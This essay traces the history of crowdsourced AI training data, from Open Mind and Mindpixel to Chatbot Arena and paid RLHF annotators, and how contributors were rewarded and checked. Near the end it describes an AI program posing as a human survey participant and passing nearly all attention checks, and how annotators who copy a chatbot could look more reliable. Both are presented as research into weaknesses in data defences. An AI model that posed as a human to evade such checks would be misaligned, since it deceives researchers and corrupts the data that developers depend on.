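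Open Mind Commons, the redesigned site, was meant to fix this by showing visitors the inferences it drew from their entries. Even a poor inference could hold a visitor's interest by giving them something to correct. This kind of reward costs almost nothing per contributor, and nobody has a reason to cheat for it. It is less clear how well the feedback worked, because Speer's survey measured how sensible the inferences were, not whether people who saw them contributed more.

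Other volunteer sites of the period gave contributors stronger reasons to take part. Liu and Miao describe how Yahoo! Answers users earned five points for answering a question, plus ten if theirs became the best answer, and lost five for asking one. Answering questions therefore earned them the points to ask their own. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, and Wikipedia gave extra privileges to users with a high reputation. Contributors to all three sites could also use the result. A programmer who answered questions on Stack Overflow, for example, might find solutions there too. By contrast, few of the people who gave Open Mind facts such as "snow is cold" had any use for a database of them.

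### Mindpixel's shares

McKinstry offered Mindpixel's contributors ownership in the form of shares. The terms survive in a mailing-list message by Molloy (2001), which appears to copy them from Mindpixel's own site. A contributor would receive 20 shares for each valid item and one share for each valid judgement of another person's item. The site asked anyone who submitted an item to judge 20 others, so submitting one item and judging 20 could earn 40 shares. This was a neat design because each submission brought about as much checking as another submission would need.

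Under the terms, contributors could also lose some of their shares if they submitted invalid items or answered inconsistently or maliciously, and they were told to answer as they thought most people would. The scheme therefore rewarded people for predicting the majority, and a specialist who knew that the majority was wrong had a reason to keep quiet. In a comment on Techdirt's *Donate Your Brain to AI Science* (2000), a reader named Ryan complained that Mindpixel did not distinguish a nuclear physicist from anyone else, so only the most basic information would come out right. Despite the offer of shares, Ryan had stopped using the site soon after joining because it was tedious to go through the junk that other people entered. The offer also did not stop people from submitting items such as "Is the Mindpixel project just a scam to make Chris McKinstry famous?"

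After a year of Mindpixel, McKinstry (2001), in *GAC*, counted more than eight million judgements and more than 50,000 items that at least 20 people had answered. He argued that Cyc and Open Mind had never checked their contents this way, so nobody could say whether people agreed on them. He later thanked nearly 50,000 contributors, who had submitted about 1.5 million items. That is about 30 each, compared with 50 each from Open Mind's first 8,000 contributors. The shares evidently did not make people submit more than MIT's unpaid volunteers did, although Mindpixel's contributors also had to judge items.

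Both founders of the rival project disliked the scheme. Stork told Kushner that people would not take part if they were "making some guy in Chile rich". Singh objected that the shares would never have any value and that McKinstry should have made the data public immediately. The number of contributors suggests that Stork was wrong. But it is hard to know how many people came for the shares and how many were just curious, because the share offer also brought Mindpixel mainstream press coverage and the site had a referral programme.

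Singh was right about the value of the shares, which under Mindpixel's terms could never have been worth much to an individual. Mindpixel planned to collect a billion items and 20 to 30 billion judgements by 2010, which would have created 40 to 50 billion shares. The site valued the data entry at more than $250 million. If the company had been worth that much, each share would have been worth about half a cent, and a full round of one submission and 20 judgements would have earned between 20 and 25 cents.

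Contributors received nothing. In June 2001, almost a year after the launch, the terms still said that Mindpixel would "soon become a corporation" and issue the shares. They promised contributors ownership of the database, the website and any products, in proportion to what each had contributed, and a vote on how to spend any surplus. Kushner concludes that McKinstry apparently did not intend to honour these promises. Shares suited a project without money because they cost it nothing unless it succeeded, while the contributors did their work first and carried the whole risk of failure.

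### Games that collect data

Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the earlier projects had failed to make the work fun. According to *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge*, his team believed this was why no project had collected anywhere near the hundreds of millions of facts that common sense was thought to require. They expected games to bring in millions of facts within a few weeks.

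The ESP Game, which von Ahn's team introduced in 2003, gave them reason for optimism. It showed two strangers the same picture. When both typed the same word, they scored points and the word became a label for the picture. By July 2008 the game had collected more than 50 million labels from 200,000 players. Players produced about 233 labels per hour and spent an average of 91 minutes on the game in total, for an expected contribution of about 350 labels each.

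The points had no value outside the game, but its designers believed they kept people playing. About 42 per cent of players had totals close to a threshold for a new rank, although totals that close made up less than 2 per cent of those possible. The designers concluded that many people played on just to reach the next rank. This is plausible, but comparing the two percentages exaggerates the effect, because not all totals are equally likely. Most players of a casual game leave early with low totals, so if some thresholds are also low, many people will finish near one by chance.

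Verbosity applied the idea to commonsense knowledge in 2006. One player, the narrator, saw a secret word such as "laptop" and completed templates such as "it has a ____". The other player tried to guess the word from these hints. Both scored when the guess was right, and they took turns as narrator during a six-minute game. A narrator who gave false hints would lose points, so telling the truth was usually the better strategy.

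In a first trial, 267 people played over a week and produced 7,871 facts, about 29 each. Raters judged around 85 per cent of a sample to be true. At 29 facts per player, a million facts would have taken about 34,000 players. An audience as large as the ESP Game's would have produced almost six million, but the ESP Game needed five years to attract that many people. Von Ahn could reasonably hope for millions of facts, but not within a few weeks.

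The scoring also rewarded hints that led to the right guess without stating a fact about the world, such as a rhyme or the first letter of the secret word. When Speer and Havasi later prepared Verbosity's data for ConceptNet, they had to filter out hints about the word's sound and spelling.

Cycorp's game, FACTory, showed players a statement from Cyc and asked whether it was true, false or nonsense. Players scored when they agreed with the majority, so, as at Mindpixel, they did better by predicting what other people would say. Witbrock and colleagues had hoped that volunteers would enjoy such work because many of Cyc's guesses were funny. Some guesses, such as that Osama bin Laden is a triangle, were unsuitable.

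They measured how quickly people can do this sort of reviewing with a similar tool, on which lightly trained reviewers judged 900 sentences. Reviewers judged about four a minute if they could skip any they were unsure of, but only one a minute when they had to find out the answers for unfamiliar sentences about the policies of terrorist organisations. A player who earns points for speed or agreement has little reason to do this extra work, so a game is better suited to things that everybody already knows.

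Common Consensus, a game based on the American television quiz *Family Feud*, asked players about everyday goals. Rodosthenous and Michael's *A Hybrid Approach to Commonsense Knowledge Acquisition* reports that its test run had few players and produced about 550 different answers. A later game instead gave players points for yes-or-no questions that a language model got wrong, and produced a test set of 14,343 questions.

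Another commonsense game, FindItOut, avoided the problem of finding an audience by recruiting players from a crowdsourcing platform, where people look for paid work. Balayn, He and colleagues (2022) describe the game in *Ready Player One! Eliciting Diverse Knowledge Using A Configurable Game*. As in the children's game *Guess Who?*, players ask each other yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden concept, and each answer rules several other concepts in or out. This format made the players' time more productive. In 2,430 rounds, 125 players generated more than 150,000 statements, over 60 a round.

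### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Volunteers reappeared after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. LAION, a German non-profit, set up OpenAssistant to build an open alternative, and asked the public to supply the kind of training data that OpenAI had paid for. Volunteers wrote requests, wrote replies as the assistant, and rated and ranked other people's replies. The dataset that LAION released in April 2023 contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. More than 13,500 people had contributed, averaging about 12 messages and 34 ratings each.

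The site had points and a leaderboard. Unlike Open Mind, it also offered contributors a chatbot that they wanted to use and were helping to train, and many of them wanted one that no company controlled. In this respect they were more like Wikipedia's editors than Open Mind's contributors.

However, people who volunteer for such a project are unrepresentative of the public. In the organisers' survey of contributors, 89 per cent were men and the median age was 26. The most active contributors also supplied a disproportionate share of the data. Who contributes matters more for ratings than it did for commonsense facts, because young men and older women are likely to agree that people sleep at night, but may well disagree about which of two answers is funnier or more tactful.

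LAION's organisers ended the project in October 2023, but its data outlasted its chatbot. In May 2023, researchers at the University of Washington had trained an open model, Guanaco, on fewer than 10,000 of OpenAssistant's conversations. Guanaco came close to ChatGPT on a small test judged by another AI model. It learned to imitate only the best-rated replies, so the volunteers' ratings served to select examples, and no reward model was involved.

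### Chatbot Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, gives its contributors free use of the models they judge. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in May 2023. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from roughly 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each.

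Liu and Miao describe an older and stricter version of this exchange. reCAPTCHA made people type words from scanned books before entering a website, and so transcribed more than 440 million words. Arena visitors, by contrast, can leave without voting, just as users of commercial chatbots can ignore the thumbs-up button. Researchers benefit because people ask about things they want to know, which no list of prepared questions can guarantee.

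The weakness is that little depends on any one vote, so a visitor who asks about tax law has little reason to check which answer is correct before choosing one. Voters also tended to favour long answers with headings and bullet points, and in August 2024 the organisers introduced a version of the ranking that corrected for length and formatting.

A more serious problem arose because the leaderboard rewarded companies far more than voters. A high place brought publicity and customers. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had reached second place. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one the public could download. When the Arena added the public version, it came 32nd. The organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

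Later that month, researchers at several universities and at Cohere, a company whose own models the Arena ranks, published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would, on average, be about 20 points too high.

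*The Leaderboard Illusion* also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received about 30 per cent. The data is valuable because developers can use it to train models that suit the tastes of the Arena's voters.

The Arena's organisers disputed some of the figures and replied that any developer could test models before release, and that there was nothing wrong with choosing the version people liked best. They also argued that new votes after the release would correct a lucky score. New votes would correct for luck, but not for unequal access to data, because a company that has learned what voters like will keep that advantage however many votes come in.

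### Contract annotators

Paid annotators have supplied most of the comparisons used to train the large commercial chatbots. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Paying annotators lets the developer choose them, set the questions and require them to follow long instructions, much as Cycorp could with its staff. Unlike Cycorp's staff, most of these annotators are contractors with no guarantee of continued work.

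In January 2023, *TIME* published the best-known report on the working conditions behind ChatGPT. It reported that OpenAI had employed the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. They read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and self-harm, and labelled what each one contained. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects harmful text. The workers did not compare a chatbot's answers, so this was not RLHF work, although people often call it that. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, at least six times what the workers took home. Sama said this also had to cover its premises, managers and other costs.

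*New York* magazine described a comparison job in June 2023. An American it called Anna spent her days talking to a chatbot and choosing the better of its two replies to each message. She earned about $14 an hour plus bonuses and preferred the work to a job in a local shop. In August 2023, *The Washington Post* reported on people in the Philippines who did various kinds of labelling for Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI owned. Of the 36 workers the newspaper interviewed, 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for tasks they had finished.

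Paying by the task encourages people to hurry, while refusing to pay for poor work gives them a reason to take care. But when the platform alone decides what counts as poor work, careful people may lose money too. Hourly pay removes this risk but gives people less reason to work quickly, so companies add time limits. In September 2025, people who rated Google's AI answers for the contractor GlobalLogic told *The Guardian* that their time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15 or less, and that they had to judge medical and other specialist answers outside their own fields. Such time limits make the comparisons cheaper but probably less reliable, and this may not show in the data because a hurried choice looks the same as a considered one.

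### The market for experts

As the models improved, developers had less use for people who could only say which answer sounded better. They began to recruit doctors, lawyers, scientists and experienced programmers, who could find mistakes in specialist answers and write difficult problems and marking criteria. Pay rose as a result, and Mercor, a recruitment company that began supplying these experts, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average.

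That rate does not give most of them a steady income. Mercor also said it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day in total, or about $50 each. At $85 an hour, that is about 35 minutes of work a day. Presumably some people worked full days while many others had no work.

Work can also end suddenly. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor closed a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people were earning $21 an hour, and invited them to join a similar one at $16. In April 2026, *Wired* reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor after a data breach, and that contractors on Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause. Higher qualifications did not always bring security or equal treatment. In September 2025, *Wired* reported that more than 200 people rating Google's AI had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some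 raters employed directly by GlobalLogic had earned $28 to $32 an hour, while others hired through subcontractors had earned $18 to $22 for the same work. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions.

In the United States, much of the legal argument has been about whether annotators are really employees. Former workers made this claim in lawsuits against Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025, and against Surge AI, one of its main competitors, in May 2025. Employees have a right to a minimum wage and overtime pay, whereas contractors may go unpaid for hours spent training or reading instructions. Scale AI said it complied with the law. TechCrunch reported that the US Department of Labor had investigated the company's practices and dropped the case in May 2025.

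The developers have their own reason to worry about these middlemen, because the tasks they order reveal what their next models will be able to do. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale AI's largest customer, planned to stop using the company. Google had expected to spend about $200 million there that year. Surge AI and Mercor both benefited because customers wanted a supplier in which no competitor held a stake.

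### Who could use the data, and who gained

| Project | What contributors received | Who could use the data | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Salaries | Cycorp and its customers; the public could use a small part, OpenCyc, from 2002 to 2017 | Cycorp's customers and staff |
| Mindpixel | A promise of shares | Anyone, but not for commercial purposes | A few researchers |
| Open Mind Common Sense | The satisfaction of teaching a computer | Anyone | Researchers and companies that used ConceptNet or the original sentences |
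| OpenAssistant | Points and an open chatbot | Anyone | Developers of open models |
| Chatbot Arena | Free use of chatbots | The public could use part of it; developers received more | Model developers and the Arena's owners |
| Commercial annotation | Pay by the hour or task | The developer that ordered it | Model developers and the owners of the data companies |

Mindpixel was the only one of these projects to promise its contributors a share of the profits, but it never made a profit. The companies that did become valuable made no such promise. Chatbot Arena's founders turned it into a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May at a valuation of $600 million, or around $200 for each of the roughly three million votes it had collected by then. Investors were paying for the company's future business as well as for those votes, and the voters had no claim on either. A further investment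 in January 2026 valued the company at $1.7 billion.

The owners of the annotation companies did even better. *Forbes* estimated in 2025 that Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, was worth about $18 billion, and that Mercor's three founders had become billionaires at 22. The companies' contractors were paid for their time, unlike Mindpixel's contributors, and would have kept the money if the models had failed. But a typical contract gives the client all rights to the work, so a physician who writes a set of marking criteria earns nothing more when the client uses it to train later models.

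No one got rich from the open projects, but other people could build on their work. Kushner reports that by 2008 the Honda Research Institute in California was using Open Mind's data to give its robots some common sense. After Singh's death, Speer and Havasi could keep developing ConceptNet without asking anyone for permission. Mindpixel's ban on commercial use was meant to protect the value of its contributors' shares, but the shares turned out to be worthless, and the ban gave companies another reason not to use the data.

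## Keeping out false, careless and dishonest answers

A project that anyone can join will attract some people who hurry, joke or cheat. McKinstry learned this before he started Mindpixel. Between 1994 and 1997 he gathered about 450,000 propositions by email and through a web form, with no defence against malice or duplicates. He set the collection aside because it was so noisy, as he explains in his posthumous book chapter *Mind as Space* (2009). Open Mind Common Sense took a similar risk in 2000, when its first site began storing whatever visitors typed.

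### Open Mind's audit of 2002

By 2002 Open Mind's collection was far too large for the team to read, so Singh and his colleagues asked seven judges to assess a random sample of 3,245 items. The judges rated 3,009 of these and marked 12.3 per cent of the rated items, about 370, as garbage. A sample of that size is accurate to within about 1.2 percentage points. If the judges were right, the full collection of about 400,000 items contained roughly 44,000 to 54,000 garbage items.

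The judges also rated items from 1 to 5 for truth, neutrality and sense, and the average for truth was 4.28. Havasi and colleagues later reported that the judges found three quarters of the statements largely true, more than four fifths largely objective and sensible, and 84 per cent common enough for someone to know by high school. These shares are more informative than the average, because an average of 4.28 could describe a collection in which almost everything was mostly true, or one in which 82 per cent was perfectly true and 18 per cent completely false. Only three quarters of the statements were largely true, so the first description must be wrong.

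Singh and his colleagues don't report how often the judges agreed. This matters because it isn't obvious what counts as "garbage". Anyone would reject "A garage is for asdfghjkl", but a lenient judge might keep "Joe is a cat" because it is true of some cat. If, for example, a strict judge would have discarded 20 per cent of the sample and a lenient one 5 per cent, the figure of 12.3 per cent depends mostly on who did the judging.

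The audit only partly answered McKinstry, who had dismissed Open Mind's unchecked contents as "hearsay" a year earlier. It showed that most of the collection was sound, but users could not learn from it which unsampled statements to trust.

### Peer review, trust ratings and catch trials

For the next version of the site, Singh's team planned to have contributors review one another's entries, to give each contributor a trust rating, and to test contributors with catch trials. These measures work best together. Reading a sentence and accepting or rejecting it takes only a few seconds, but the reviewer may be as careless as the author. Trust ratings reduce this problem by giving more weight to reliable people. The evidence for the ratings comes from catch trials, in which the organisers mix in items whose answers they already know and see who gets them wrong.

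Researchers still use the same method to select annotators. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well language models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with degrees and near-perfect approval ratings on Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They then showed each candidate ten pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, and accepted only those who chose correctly at least nine times.

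This test works well against people who don't read the questions. Someone who guesses has about a 1 per cent chance of getting nine or more right out of ten, while a careful person who is right 95 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance. The test is weaker against half-hearted work, because a person who reads half of the pairs properly and guesses on the rest will be right about 75 per cent of the time and has roughly a one in four chance of passing. Easy questions also test only whether a person is paying attention, not whether they can tell a good legal answer from a plausible bad one.

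### ConceptNet's scores

ConceptNet 3 used a simple form of peer review. Each statement began with a score of 1, for the person who entered it, and gained a point whenever someone else independently entered a sentence with the same meaning. Visitors to Open Mind Commons could also add or subtract a point by voting. If the score fell to zero or below, the system treated the statement as unreliable and stopped using it to draw analogies.

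For statements with scores above zero, influence on analogies grew with the logarithm of the score, so going from 10 supporters to 100 added about as much weight as going from 1 to 10. This kept a few very popular statements from outweighing the rest. The highest-scoring English statement was "Dogs are a kind of animal", which 101 people had apparently entered independently, almost twice the figure for "Hockey is a sport". The count may include sentences that the first site had reused as prompts, as Speer found with the count for baseball.

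A low score marked a statement as useless, not false. ConceptNet stored denials separately, so "People don't want to be hurt" could have a high score because many people had affirmed it.

Every vote counted equally towards a statement's score, with no rating of how trustworthy the voter was, so one hostile visitor could disable any statement that had a single supporter. A score of 1 could mean either that nobody had checked a statement or that ten people had supported it and nine had rejected it. Counting supporters also could not screen out offensive statements that many people endorsed, so ConceptNet's developers had to filter those separately.

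### Mindpixel's majority

Mindpixel kept the full record of judgements, so it could distinguish an unchecked item from a disputed one. The site first compared each new proposition with those it already held and gave no credit for a duplicate. It then randomly selected 20 items for the contributor to judge. Each item's measured probability of truth was the share of people who answered "true". If people's answers to an item were no better than random, its author lost the credit for it.

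Mindpixel had to show users a lot of rubbish before it could reject any. In the comments on Slashdot's *(Artificial) Mind Meld* (2000), a reader listed some of the items then awaiting judgement, including "What is the sky?", which has no yes-or-no answer, and "GAC doesn't like frenchness" (GAC was Mindpixel's program). The reader thought the project could never succeed if a tenth of its database was garbage. A reply, evidently McKinstry's, explained that these were only candidates. Nothing entered the database without a stable response from 30 random users, and people who submitted garbage could damage only their own reliability ratings.

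That reply was too optimistic about both the number of checks and what they could achieve. By July 2001 McKinstry gave the minimum as 20 people per item. Circa2000's *Teaching the Web to Think* (2001) described visitors rating ten items after each submission, and reported nearly 8 million measurements of more than 355,000 items, or about 22 each. When McKinstry wrote *Mind as Space*, he had more than a million propositions and just under 10 million responses, so the average had fallen to about ten per item and at most half of the items could have reached 20.

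Even 20 answers are a small sample. If people answered by tossing coins, 15 or more of the 20 would agree about 4 per cent of the time, so by the usual statistical standard an item needs at least 15 matching answers to count as better than random. A proposition that 70 per cent of all users would call true would fall short of 15 in 58 per cent of samples, and an honest author could lose credit for it.

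McKinstry's own examples show how the rule could penalize a true statement. "Is westlife a pop group?" had a measured probability of 0.50. Westlife was a very successful Irish boy band, so the correct answer was yes, but many of Mindpixel's users had probably never heard of it. They could not say so, because McKinstry refused to allow "unknown" as an answer. He believed that forcing people to choose would reveal knowledge they were not conscious of having. In this case, people who didn't know the band seem to have guessed, which gave the question the same score as a meaningless item.

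Some of the other examples accidentally worked as catch trials. Only 1 per cent of answers to "You are a rock" were "true", compared with 17 per cent for "You are not human" and 13 per cent for "You have never seen the sky". If jokers had caused most of the errors, they would surely have answered "true" to "You are a rock" as well. More likely, the negatives confused people, who answered "true" to mean that they were human. Mindpixel would have recorded each of these mistakes as disagreement with the majority, although the wording caused them.

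### Cyc's trained staff

Cyc avoided the problem of anonymous pranksters by employing its contributors. Its staff checked assertions by hand and could correct a faulty entry, whereas Mindpixel could only reject one. They often corrected an assertion by stating when it applied. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The staff could assign the general statement to an everyday context and store the surgical exception separately.

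Lenat and colleagues originally gave each assertion a number for its certainty, which caused trouble even among trained staff. Nobody knew the real probabilities, so staff invented them. When one rule had to override another, they adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the system became unmanageable. The team replaced most of the numbers with comparisons, such as "this assertion is less likely than that one", and the program weighed arguments for and against a conclusion.

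Formal logic also lets a program search for contradictions. Cycorp had a prototype that examined other organisations' data and could flag an employee listed as hired before being born. Such a check catches a false entry only if it conflicts with something already in the knowledge base. It also cannot detect a mistaken assumption that all the staff share.

### Working out whom to believe

Mindpixel's percentages and ConceptNet's scores both treat all contributors as equally reliable, although statisticians already had a better method. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records in which several observers may report the same fact differently and nobody knows the correct answer.

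In this example, the error rates are known. Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time. Before they answer, a statement is equally likely to be true or false. Ana calls it true, and Ben and Carl call it false.

If the statement is true, Ana is right and the other two are wrong. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If the statement is false, Ana is wrong and the others are right, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The answers are therefore four times as likely if the statement is true:

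odds for "true" = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 9 × 4/9 = 4

Ana has an 80 per cent chance of being right, although she is in the minority. Mindpixel would have given the statement a probability of 0.33.

In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, and estimating them seems to require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene's method escapes this circle by working in rounds:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth.
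2. Compare each contributor's answers with the provisional truths to estimate how often he or she errs.
3. Use these error rates, as in Ana's case, to recalculate the probability of each possible answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates separate error rates for true and false statements. A contributor who clicks "true" every time is right about every true statement and wrong about every false one, so the answers carry no information and the method gives them no weight. The method can also use a saboteur's answers, because reversing the answers of someone who is wrong 80 per cent of the time makes them right 80 per cent of the time. But most contributors need to be better than chance, since otherwise the method may treat the saboteurs as the honest contributors.

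*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in a simulation. In one version, two of the twelve annotators were hostile, the annotators missed correct matches more often than they raised false alarms, and three of them labelled each item. Majority voting recovered 79.4 per cent of the correct labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1 per cent. In another version, which had no hostile annotators, the method's lead was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points. The results suggest that the method is most useful when some contributors are biased or dishonest, although the conditions favoured it, since the simulated annotators presumably made their mistakes independently.

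Mindpixel's data suited this method because many people had judged the same items. Its nearly 50,000 users had recorded about 200 judgements each. Open Mind's free sentences were much less suitable, because most people had typed something different. The method also assumes that every question has one correct answer, so it would treat an honest difference of opinion as an error.

### When people make the same mistake

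Dawid and Skene's method multiplies the contributors' chances together, which is valid only if they make their mistakes independently. Once we know the correct answer, learning that Ben got it wrong should not change our estimate of the chance that Carl did too. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the method's key assumption.

Suppose that Ana, who is right 90 per cent of the time, now faces six people who are each right 60 per cent of the time. She says "true" and they all say "false". If the six reached their answers separately, the odds for "true" are 9 × (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 0.79 to 1, so "false" is slightly more likely. But if all six copied the same website, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the odds for "true" are 9 × (0.4/0.6), or 6 to 1. The method would wrongly choose "false" because it counted one mistake six times.

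The damage can be greater when the method has to estimate the error rates. People who copy from the same source agree with one another, so they often form the majority and look reliable. Ana keeps disagreeing with the provisional truth, so her rating falls. Shared mistakes can have the same effect without any copying. Many honest people believe that bulls hate the colour red, and asking more of them will only make the error look better established. McKinstry justified his 20 judgements by appealing to the central limit theorem, but a larger sample only measures more precisely what people believe, whether or not it is true.

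AI developers now meet this problem when they use several language models as judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a case with three judges, two of which share training data and prompts and so tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes the judges err independently picks the wrong label even when given each judge's true accuracy. The paper's alternative includes a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree regardless of the truth.

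Dawid and Skene's method treats the points on a rating scale as separate categories, while the quality of an answer may vary smoothly. *AGORA* (2026) finds, through mathematical analysis, that this mismatch causes a loss of accuracy that more data does not remove.

### Two annotation operations of 2022

The makers of early chatbots, like the commonsense projects, had to choose between selecting contributors carefully and collecting a lot of data from anyone willing to contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic chose differently, and published detailed accounts within weeks of each other in 2022.

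OpenAI screened the people who labelled its training data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers graded out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75 per cent agreement with its researchers and a writing grade of 6, but did not apply these limits rigidly. Successful candidates received training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

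These annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. If chance agreement was 50 per cent, their kappa was about 0.45, well below the 0.79 that Łupkowski and Jurowska found among people answering McKinstry's questions. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, without screening them, to see whether other people would share the first group's preferences. Members of the second group agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 per cent of the time.

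This shows that a high agreement rate is weak evidence of careful selection, though it doesn't prove that the screening was useless. OpenAI wanted people who would notice what might offend different groups, and such people may disagree more often because they notice more. The instructions also changed during the project. Annotators had to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same judgement could have been right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

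Anthropic relied on lighter checks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company invited experienced American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with its models and choose between two replies at each turn. Roughly 20 people produced about 80 per cent of the data. Researchers read samples of these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and raised varied topics, expecting them to be better judges too. They banned a few people for very poor work, but did not select workers by how well they chose between replies. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more closely.

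When Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63 per cent of the time, which they called poor. OpenAI's figure of 73 per cent, which people often compare with this one, measures agreement among annotators rather than between annotators and researchers. A better comparison is with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, in which annotators and researchers agreed about 73 per cent of the time on which of two summaries was better. The gap is still ten points, but choosing between summaries is a narrower task than judging open conversation, and Anthropic suspected that its 320 examples were unusually hard.

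Anthropic's approach made the data depend heavily on a few people. If 20 workers supplied 80 per cent of roughly 160,000 comparisons, each supplied about 6,500 on average. One person's odd taste could affect 4 per cent of the dataset, whereas an average Mindpixel user supplied about one judgement in 50,000. Dawid and Skene's method could not have corrected for this, because only the person having the conversation judged each comparison.

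### How much checking helps

The obvious remedy is to ask several people about each comparison. In OpenAI's summary project, taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Agreement should have risen to about 81 per cent if the annotators had erred independently and all the comparisons had been equally difficult. The shortfall suggests that some pairs were hard for everyone, or that the researchers' own choices were doubtful. Three judgements also cost three times as much as one, and the same money could have paid for judgements on three different comparisons. Dropping the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

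Developers can tolerate much random error because the reward model learns from many comparisons. If careless annotators choose at random, their mistakes favour short answers as often as long ones and largely cancel out. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the judgements of the company's researchers slightly more often than the workers who had trained it did.

Errors that annotators share do not cancel out. Anthropic told its workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. A reward model trained on such choices will give higher scores to replies with links, whether or not the links work. In one test about American presidential elections, Anthropic's reward models scored a confident reply with several errors much higher than one that admitted ignorance. The researchers had written both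 replies, so they differed from anything in the training data, but one would expect this kind of mistake from annotators who do not look things up.

Some disagreement among annotators comes from what they are asked to judge. In early trials, Anthropic's workers sometimes became confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also choose the less harmful reply. *Safe RLHF* (2023) asked separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 69 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 67 per cent about safety, but only 62 per cent of the time when they had to combine both in a single choice. Separating the questions produced an improvement comparable to OpenAI's gain from using three annotators.

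Developers of the leading chatbots have since published much less about how they check their annotators, so the clearest recent accounts come from academic research. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants respect people's ability to make their own choices, 468 Prolific workers judged 900 answers. The researchers included attention checks and asked the workers to explain the problems they found, but agreement was still low. On a measure similar to kappa, the average worker scored only 0.32 against the mean rating of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' mean rating.

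The model did better partly because individual people's ratings are noisy, which lowers their agreement with any standard. This does not necessarily mean that the model was right more often, although the researchers usually sided with it when they examined the disagreements. They suggested that the workers may have lacked time or specialist knowledge, neither of which attention checks can provide.

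The choice of crowdsourcing platform matters too. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, compared Mechanical Turk with Prolific and Connect using 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who answer honestly should tend to reject one statement if they accept the other. Random clicking would remove this pattern, and agreeing with everything would reverse it. The test looks for contradictions within each person's replies, so unlike an ordinary catch trial, it needs no correct answers. Kay concluded that data collected on Mechanical Turk shouldn't be trusted.

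### Annotators who use chatbots

Catch trials rely on inattentive people giving wrong answers, but someone who pastes the question into a chatbot can answer correctly without paying attention. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sean Westwood, describes an AI program that filled in surveys while posing as a human participant and passed 99.8 per cent of the attention checks. Westwood was testing survey defences rather than RLHF annotation, but surveys and annotation projects use many of the same checks.

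Checks based on agreement may be even worse, because they could reward annotators who secretly submit a model's choices. If o3 agrees with the average worker better than most workers do, an annotator who copies o3 will look unusually reliable. A trust rating would then give that annotator more influence, and Mindpixel's rules would have let them keep all their shares. Comparisons are also harder to police than written work, because the annotator submits only a choice between two answers, with no prose for a detector to examine.

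Dawid and Skene's method is vulnerable for the same reason. Ten annotators who consult the same chatbot will share its mistakes, like the six people who read the same website, and their agreement will make them look like experts. A developer who paid for ten human opinions may have received only one, from a competitor's model. Developers often use AI judges deliberately, but then they know which model they are using and can test it for bias.

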